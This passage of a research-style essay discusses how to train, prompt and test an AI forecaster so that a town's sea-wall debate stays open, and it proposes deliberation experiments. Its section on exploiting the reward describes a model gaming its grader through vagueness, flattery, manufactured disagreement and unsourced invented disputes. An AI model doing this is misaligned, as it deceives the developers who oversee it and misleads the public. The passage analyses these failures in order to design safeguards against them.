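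Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, which makes sense for measuring what the text conveys. But people in a town should use what they know when they read a forecast. The harbour master, for example, should combine it with years of watching the north end sink. A forecaster for public use should learn to write text that helps people do this.

Damani, Chandak, Turtel, Ye and their colleagues went back to scoring short answers and probabilities. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

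### The missing reward for keeping a question open

All these rewards score the closing and open answers about the sea wall equally if they give the same probability. If both state 37.4%, for example, they get the same Brier score whether or not water tops the defence. Including the three thresholds, the option of raising the defence or the question about local knowledge doesn't raise the score. Band and colleagues' reward also scores the two answers equally whenever both leave readers with the same figure.

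Training a model on readers' accuracy alone could even favour a closing answer, which leaves out the reasons, over an open one, which gives them. Suppose everyone who reads the closing answer accepts its forecast of 37.4%, while the open answer leaves half of its readers at 30% and half at 45% because they find different reasons convincing. If 37.4% is right, the open answer's readers have an expected Brier score that is worse by 0.0056 on average. The model would then learn to leave out the reasons.

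A developer could instead reward the discussion itself and use accuracy as a limit. **This is a proposal, not an established method:**

> Maximise the average of D, subject to the average of (r − y)² being no higher than c.

D is a measured discussion outcome, such as whether readers can name something that would change the forecast. The reader's probability after reading is r, the outcome y is 1 or 0, and c is a ceiling on readers' average Brier score. Training could work like this:

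1. Take events that have resolved, but only after the model's training data ended.
2. Give one group of readers nothing but the forecast figure, and set c slightly above their average Brier score.
3. Have the model write several answers around the same figure. Software should insert the figure, so that the model can't change it to provoke a reaction.
4. Ask other readers for their own probabilities after they read an answer, let them discuss it, and measure D.
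5. Reward the model with D − λ(r − y)². Raise the weight λ when readers' average score exceeds c, and lower it when there is room to spare.

The ceiling is needed because inaccurate answers can produce good discussions. If the council announced that the flood risk was "a coin toss", more residents might come to the meeting and argue harder than if it had announced 37.4%. A reward based only on discussion would then favour "a coin toss". But if the true chance is 37.4%, readers who believe 50% have an expected Brier score of 0.250 instead of 0.234. A ceiling of 0.240 rules out "a coin toss" but allows "about 40%", which scores 0.235.

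Under that ceiling, readers' estimates can fall anywhere from about 30% to 45%, which happens to be the range between the accountant's and the swimmer's thresholds.

The limit applies to readers' accuracy, whether or not they agree with the AI. The harbour master, for example, may be right to stay at 60%. Under a rule that kept readers close to the AI's forecast, that would count as a failure. Comparing readers' forecasts with outcomes over many questions would show whether people like the harbour master were improving on the AI's forecast.

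One event can't show whether an answer is within the limit. If water tops the defence, the coin toss will score better than the accurate forecast, at 0.250 against 0.392. The expected difference of 0.016 is small compared with how much chance can change the scores on a single event. A developer would need about 240 independent events with similar probabilities for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

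Holding discussions on hundreds of questions would be expensive, and most of the questions would be about near-term events that few people care about. Developers would be tempted to use simulated readers and AI judges instead, which would make the reward easier to exploit.

### How a model could exploit the reward

The easiest way for a model to game this training is to be vague. An answer that only lists things the flood risk might depend on leaves room for debate, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that an AI judge may score it highly. The ceiling should rule out many of these answers, because a resident who learns nothing and sticks with an unfounded guess of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.309. But a vague answer would pass if readers already had good estimates.

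Flattery is harder to catch because it needn't change anyone's probability estimate. A chatbot that praises every comment may keep people talking without improving what they say. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An AI judge might therefore give a meeting a high score because the participants praised each other.

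A model could also create disagreement by writing one version that leads some residents to 30% and another that leads their neighbours to 45%. Both figures pass the 0.240 ceiling, and the town would then argue about a difference that came from the model. Everyone should therefore read the same text. The model could still invent a dispute in that text, for example by stating that engineers doubt the tide gauge, so a claim without a source should disqualify the answer, however much discussion it produces.

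A model may learn what its grader rewards and aim for that. Band and colleagues added a style penalty to guard against this, because their writer could have learned to score well with the artificial readers without helping real ones. A model trained on a discussion score would have the same incentive to write for its grader.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a partial remedy by adding a fault, such as vagueness, to ordinary answers and training the reward model to score the originals higher. Its disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% across the five faults, so most of the disagreement remained. A developer could use the same method to train a reward model to score a specific account of the town's flood risk above a vague rewrite of it. The method only works for faults that somebody has already identified.

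Checking forecasts against outcomes is a better safeguard, since wording can't change whether an event happened. This is another reason to make accuracy a fixed requirement instead of one part of a general quality score. For the discussion measure, developers can change the AI judges during training and keep a final test with real people whose reactions were never used to train the model. If the judges' scores keep rising while those people's discussions stay the same, the model is learning to produce what the judges score highly.

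### Training, prompts, principles and templates

Instead of training a model, designers can more cheaply give it written principles, a detailed prompt for each answer, or a fixed template to fill in.

| Method | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Making sure that every answer includes the thresholds, the other options and the rating of the evidence | Can force in weak arguments, and suits unusual questions badly |
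| Prompt | Adapting the reasons and wording to the question, and changing the rules quickly | The model may follow the instructions unevenly |
| Written principles | Cases that nobody foresaw | Too general to settle the choice of numbers, words or order |
| Training on outcomes | Accurate probabilities | Needs many resolved events, and ignores discussion |
| Training on discussion | Possibly the whole answer | Untested and easy to exploit |

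Ye and colleagues' results give some idea of how much training improves the forecast itself. Murphy's method, which guides a model's research and makes it keep an explicit record of its beliefs, improved the untrained model's score from 0.731 to 0.671. Training then lowered the score to 0.626, so more than half of the total improvement came from the method alone. On a second set of questions, the method improved the score less, from 0.612 to 0.592, and training lowered it further to 0.528.

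Tao and colleagues found that prompting can also improve wording, but the models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested described certainty badly even when the prompt included the allowed phrases. Software can calculate the thresholds and choose a phrase by a fixed rule, so there is no reason to leave either task to the model.

Written principles can guide training as well as individual answers, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer follows them. A model judge may favour vague or flattering answers even when applying a principle that forbids both.

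For now, the council should choose a forecaster with a good record on resolved questions and put its figures into a fixed template. A prompted model can write the reasons for a higher or lower figure, but should leave out any reason with weak evidence. The engineer can check the result in an evening. Training on discussion makes sense only for a developer that serves many towns, and only once people trust a measure of discussion more than their own impression of the meeting.

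## Testing whether the output keeps a question open

The council can't tell by rereading its leaflet whether the leaflet will keep the debate open. Accuracy benchmarks don't help either, because an answer that closes debate can contain the same forecast as one that keeps it open. Somebody has to test the leaflet on people. The cheap tests should come first, because if ten readers misread the leaflet, there is no point in paying hundreds of groups to discuss it.

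| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | What about ten readers think the leaflet means | Someone mistakes the event, or can't name anything that would change the forecast | That misreadings are rare |
| Probability taken away | The chance that several hundred readers think the leaflet gives, and the chance they believe | Many readers put the leaflet's figure on the wrong side of somebody's threshold | That readers thought about the figure |
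| Reliance and checking | How far people move towards the forecast, and which sources they open | People drop good knowledge of their own, or check less than they would with a bare figure | What people would say in front of their neighbours |
| Group discussion | The reasons, challenges and new facts that come up | Groups raise fewer reasons, or less local knowledge, than groups with no forecast | That real voters would behave the same way |
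| Monitoring in use | Corrections, questions, press reports and attendance | Nobody corrects the forecast, or newspapers drop its conditions | What caused any change |

### What readers think the leaflet says

The comprehension test can use Fischhoff's method of asking people to repeat a message in their own words. The interviewer should also ask whether a sensible person could accept the forecast and still vote the other way. If one reader in five shares a misunderstanding, ten interviews have an 89% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If one in twenty shares it, which would be 2,000 people in a town of 40,000, the chance is only 40%.

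Confidence ratings need the most probing. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans about labels such as "85% confident" on a chatbot's answers. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings within one interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they are a good reason to ask residents what they think "low confidence" describes, as well as whether they noticed it.

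An online survey can then measure what probability readers take from the leaflet. It needs to ask what chance the leaflet gives and, separately, what readers themselves think the chance is. Answers to the first question should be close to 40%. If many readers answer below 30% or above 45%, the accountant or the swimmer could vote based on a figure that nobody forecast. Answers to the second question can vary much more. A harbour master who answers 40% and then 60% has understood the leaflet and disagrees with it, but if the survey asked only the second question, the 60% would look like a misreading.

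The survey needs a few hundred people because individual answers vary. If the answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer needs about 250 readers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two wordings.

Respondents should also answer the survey before they are told how similar forecasts turned out. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a confidence label or sources. The labels and sources slightly changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The town's residents won't know whether the forecast was right before they vote, so their first impression matters more than it would for a question they could look up.

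### An experiment on checking AI answers

Measuring reliance requires an estimate from each person before and after they see the forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this with a "City Manager Game", in which players make a forecast, receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and forecast again. A simple measure is how far someone moves toward the advice, divided by how far their first estimate was from it. The nurse who went from 10% to 20% after reading "about 40%" scores one third. The measure is unreliable for people who start near 40%, because the divisor is close to zero.

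Someone who knows nothing about the coast can reasonably move their estimate a long way toward the forecast. To detect harmful deference, the developer could give half the participants a card with a fact that the forecast missed, such as that the flood gate by the fish market no longer shuts properly. People with the card should end up with higher estimates than people without it. If both groups finish at 40%, the forecast has led people with the card to discard what they knew.

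The developer should also record what people look up. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they checked chatbots' answers some of the time, but people don't always do what they say they do.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that is a good model for this stage because it logged people's behaviour. The researchers gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions, each with an AI response that was right half the time. A quarter saw the response with no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could open links in the response or search the web before answering.

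More detail about uncertainty didn't make people more careful. Those who saw the shaded words gave the same answer as the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were shown no uncertainty. The diagram didn't raise agreement with the AI, but people who saw it opened fewer links and made fewer searches. The single score and the diagram both made people less sure of their own answers. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant difference.

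The diagram result should worry anyone who prefers the open answer about the sea wall, because the diagram, much like the open answer, set out arguments for and against the AI's claim with a figure for each. People who see an argument laid out so neatly may feel that someone has already examined it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest a more favorable explanation, that the diagram gave people enough information to judge the response without looking elsewhere. Since accuracy didn't change, we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

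The experiment is more useful as a method than as a ranking of displays. The displays also differed in graphic design and in how their uncertainty was estimated, so the amount of detail may not have caused the differences in results. The rise in agreement was only just statistically significant, and the study compared many outcomes.

A developer adapting this test to the town could score whether people notice an error in the supporting facts, because their answers about whether water will top the flood defence can't be scored yet. Half the test leaflets could give the height of the defence as 330 cm, while the linked record says 320 cm. The developer would count how many people notice the error, and tell everyone about it afterwards. If fewer people notice it with the open answer than with a bare "37.4%", the reasons in the open answer are discouraging people from checking.

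### How to measure a discussion

People who check a forecast at home may still keep quiet at a meeting. The developer therefore also has to study groups, though every available measure of discussion has a serious weakness.

The best-known measure is the Discourse Quality Index, which Li and colleagues used to score discussions after people had talked to a chatbot. In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue. Coders note whether anyone stopped the speaker from taking part normally, how completely the speaker justified a proposal, and whether the speaker appealed to the common good or to a group's interests. They also score respect for the groups affected, for other people's proposals and for counterarguments, and whether the speaker looked for a compromise. Two coders who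 scored a 1998 House of Commons debate agreed on 91.5% of their judgements, but on only 73% of those about the level of justification.

To test a forecast with the index, a developer would have to add a code for questions and challenges about the facts. Coders score only speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what to do. They would score "We should build it, because the computer says 37.4%" but not "Has anyone measured the north end?", although the question could be the most useful sentence of the evening.

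The index also has no pass mark, but Bächtiger and Lindell offer some comparisons. At a European citizens' forum on migration, about 10% of contributions gave two or more complete reasons, compared with 39% in a set of parliamentary debates and 68% in four unusually good sessions of a Swiss committee. But only 4% of the citizens' contributions were disrespectful, compared with 24% in the parliamentary debates. Since a town meeting might look poor or excellent depending on what it is compared with, the developer should compare leaflets with one another.

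A high score may not mean that people are thinking together. In *Conclusion and research outlook* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009), some of the index's developers acknowledge that reliable coding doesn't make it valid. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that such measures capture how participants talk, not whether they reason together. In an extreme case involving AI agents, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated discussions in which no agent changed its position scored at least as high as the others on every measure except appeals to the common good.

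AI can do the coding cheaply, but it does some parts of the index better than others. When Li and colleagues compared their AI's scores with people's, the totals correlated at 0.70, but the scores for respect towards affected groups correlated at only 0.05. One likely reason is that most messages got the same score for respect, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Counting the distinct reasons that a group raises is simpler, but it gives a trivial reason the same weight as a decisive one. It also favours leaflets that supply reasons, because people can read those reasons aloud. The count should therefore leave out any reason printed in any of the leaflets, even for groups that never saw it.

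A better test of understanding is to ask people afterwards for reasons on both sides. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir count the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion and for the opposite one. According to the wiki page *Argument repertoire*, scores rise with education, age and interest in politics, so a difference between two real meetings might only reflect who attended. Randomly assigning people to the groups being compared removes this problem on average.

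This measure fits the aim well, because a resident who can explain an opponent's vote has seen that the forecast didn't settle the matter. Some evidence suggests that disagreement helps people do this. *Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion*, based on a survey of 1,684 Americans in 2000, found that people who encountered more disagreement in conversation better understood others' reasons. A survey can't show which came first, since people who understand their opponents may be more willing to talk to them.

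The spread of views after a discussion is easy to measure, but a narrower spread isn't evidence that debate has closed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than groups that had watched an unrelated video, and their views also narrowed more. Discussion reduced the gap between each group's most extreme opinions by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups and by 0.37 in the video groups.

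For the town, it helps to measure the spread of people's probability estimates separately from the spread of their votes. If the harbour master describes the north end and everyone's estimate moves towards 50%, people have learned something, but their votes may still differ because residents have different thresholds. The developer should also track individual responses, because group totals stay the same if ten people switch in each direction.

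The most direct sign that a forecast has left debate open is that somebody disputes it. Coders should count general dismissals, such as a resident saying that computers are always wrong, separately from specific challenges, such as a resident asking what the forecast assumes about the height of the flood defence.

A good result would be people raising more reasons, understanding their opponents better and bringing up facts missing from the forecast, while still knowing what was in the leaflet, even if they end up agreeing. More disagreement isn't a success in itself, since a confusing or insulting leaflet would also start arguments.

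### Five leaflets for the sea wall

An experiment on the town's vote could compare five leaflets. All of them would give the height of the defence, past sea levels, the cost of the wall and the damage a flood might do. They would differ in what they add about the chance that water tops the defence before 2040:

| Leaflet | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No forecast | Nothing |
| Exact figure | "37.4%" |
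| Range | "About 40%, with estimates from 22% to 55%" |
| Range with confidence and reasons | The same range, a low confidence rating, and what could move the figure to 25% or 60% |
| Scenarios | 25% with a slow sea, 50% with a fast sea and 60% with a low north end, but no overall figure |

Comparing the "37.4%" leaflet with the one that gives no forecast would test whether an exact figure reduces debate. Comparing it with the fourth leaflet would show whether the council's extra work is worthwhile. The shorter leaflets should include some neutral text, such as a history of the promenade, so that length alone doesn't explain the results.

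The participants should come from other coastal towns. Handing five different leaflets to the town's own voters would interfere with the vote, and the experiment needs more people than the council could easily find there. It could run like this:

1. Ask each person only how they would vote on the wall. Li and colleagues kept their opening survey this short because further questions might have prompted people to reflect before the experiment began.
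2. Form groups of six that each include supporters and opponents, and assign each group to a leaflet at random.
3. Give one member of each group the card about the flood gate, which none of the leaflets mentions.
4. Let the group discuss the wall for half an hour, with no requirement to agree.
5. Ask everyone privately for a vote, a probability, reasons on both sides, and something that would change the forecast.
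6. Remove the figures from the transcripts before anyone codes them, so that coders can't tell which leaflet a group read.

The main result should be the average number of reasons that people in each group can give for the side they oppose, not counting reasons printed in any leaflet. The share of groups that mention the flood gate would test whether the forecast keeps local knowledge out of the discussion.

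The groups, not the individuals, determine how large the experiment has to be, because people who talk to one another stop being independent. The number of groups needed for each leaflet is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference the experiment should be able to detect, measured in standard deviations of the group averages. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With d = 0.4, each leaflet needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98 groups, or 588 people in groups of six. Five leaflets need 490 groups, or 2,940 people.

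If the standard deviation across groups is about one reason per person, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations means 0.4 more reasons per person. With the same 98 groups, the experiment could also detect an increase from 50% to about 69% in the share of groups that discuss the flood gate.

An effect of 0.4 is probably optimistic, since Li and colleagues' chatbot achieved only about 0.3 and a change of wording in a leaflet may well do less. Smaller effects need far more people:

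| Effect to detect | Groups per leaflet | People per leaflet | People for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 588 | 2,940 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 1,044 | 5,220 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 2,352 | 11,760 |

Including both supporters and opponents in every group should help, because the effect in Li and colleagues' study was 0.38 among groups whose members disagreed at the start. Groups of three would also cut the cost because they need half as many people, but they leave less room for anyone to sit silently through the discussion, and that silence is one of the effects the experiment is meant to detect.

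Comparing many pairs of leaflets makes a false alarm more likely. The simplest solution is to choose one main comparison in advance, preferably "37.4%" against the range with confidence and reasons, and treat the rest as exploratory. Testing four comparisons to the same strict standard would take about 140 groups per leaflet. A developer with less money could start with only the two leaflets in the main comparison, which would require 1,176 people.

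Finding no difference would also need careful reporting. With 98 groups for each leaflet, an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.28, so an effect nearly as large as the chatbot's would still be plausible.

At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, an hour each for 2,940 people would cost about $59,000. The test would need to recruit more people than that, because only 80% of the people Li and colleagues recruited ended up in a group that finished, and a group of six is more likely to lose someone than a group of three. A developer that serves many towns could afford this once, but the council can't, so it should stop after the comprehension test and the survey.

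### Can simulated groups replace people?

A developer could instead run the experiment overnight with language models playing the residents. Several recent studies compare such simulations with real people, with mostly discouraging results.

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2017 exercise in which South Korean citizens spent three days discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real participants' survey records and simulated the discussion with six models. Among the real participants who took a side, 57% initially wanted to finish the reactors. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the discussion, support was 59% among the real participants, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping.

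Most of the simulations also ended in nearly the same place when the agents couldn't see what the others had written. An argument persuaded fewer agents when it seemed to come from another participant than when it had no source, but 81–93% of agents changed sides when the researchers presented it as the agent's own earlier statement. A simulated meeting can therefore look like a lively exchange even when the agents are mostly responding to themselves.

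Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle. Each agent started with one real participant's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups with a model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but comparing the answers that people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps, 34 and 44 points.

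On a reworded version of the puzzle, groups in reasoning mode agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. If simulated residents all accepted the council's forecast, a developer might conclude that the leaflet had closed the debate, even though the agents would have agreed whatever they read.

This bias may go the other way on questions of value, so subtracting 34 points from any simulated agreement would not reliably correct for it. When Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held on to their opinions more than the students had. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the sea wall involves both facts and values, so nobody can say in advance which way the simulated residents would be wrong.

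An even bigger problem for this purpose is that the agents almost always speak, so they can't show whether a confident forecast keeps people quiet. In Shao's study, about 20% of the people never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the agents, which were also free to pass.

AI readers can also react differently from people to the format of an answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two AIs. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which could be wrong. This is encouraging for answers that give the best case on each side, but a gain in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the two formats differ in effect.

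The same kind of debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain than the human readers. A developer who tested the two-sided format only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned it, even though it helps people.

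Panels of AI judges are also a poor model of a meeting. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. In a panel of copies, a simulated harbour master might give in to the majority even when right about the north end.

A developer can still use simulations to prepare the experiment by checking the software, practising coding transcripts and collecting arguments that the leaflets should address. Jang and colleagues suggest the last use because their agents produced varied arguments on both sides, but they had no data on whether real citizens would raise the same ones. Simulated results should never count towards the 98 groups.

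### After the council publishes

Once the leaflet is out and the chatbot is running, the council can see which parts of the answer people open and what they ask. It should also count the corrections residents send in and how many changed the forecast, and check whether the local newspaper leaves out the range and the reasons.

If nobody corrects a forecast, it may be sound, or people may have stopped examining it. The council could phone fifty residents and ask what would change the forecast. If hardly any of them can answer, the council shouldn't treat the lack of corrections as approval.

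These records can't show whether the format caused what happened. A town hall might be full more because of last week's storm than because of the leaflet. A developer with many customers could assign formats to whole towns at random, so that neighbours still read the same text. But towns would then replace the groups in the calculation, and detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would need 98 towns for each format.

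Readers' interpretations of forecasts also change with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people began by assuming that a more confident AI was more accurate. Over repeated rounds, many learned to interpret the confidence of an AI that consistently overstated or understated its accuracy. Residents who use the council's system for short-range questions, such as whether the promenade will close this weekend, may learn to do the same. If an update then makes the model better calibrated, they may keep correcting for a fault it no longer has. The developer should therefore repeat the comprehension test and the survey after every major update, and include some regular users among the readers.
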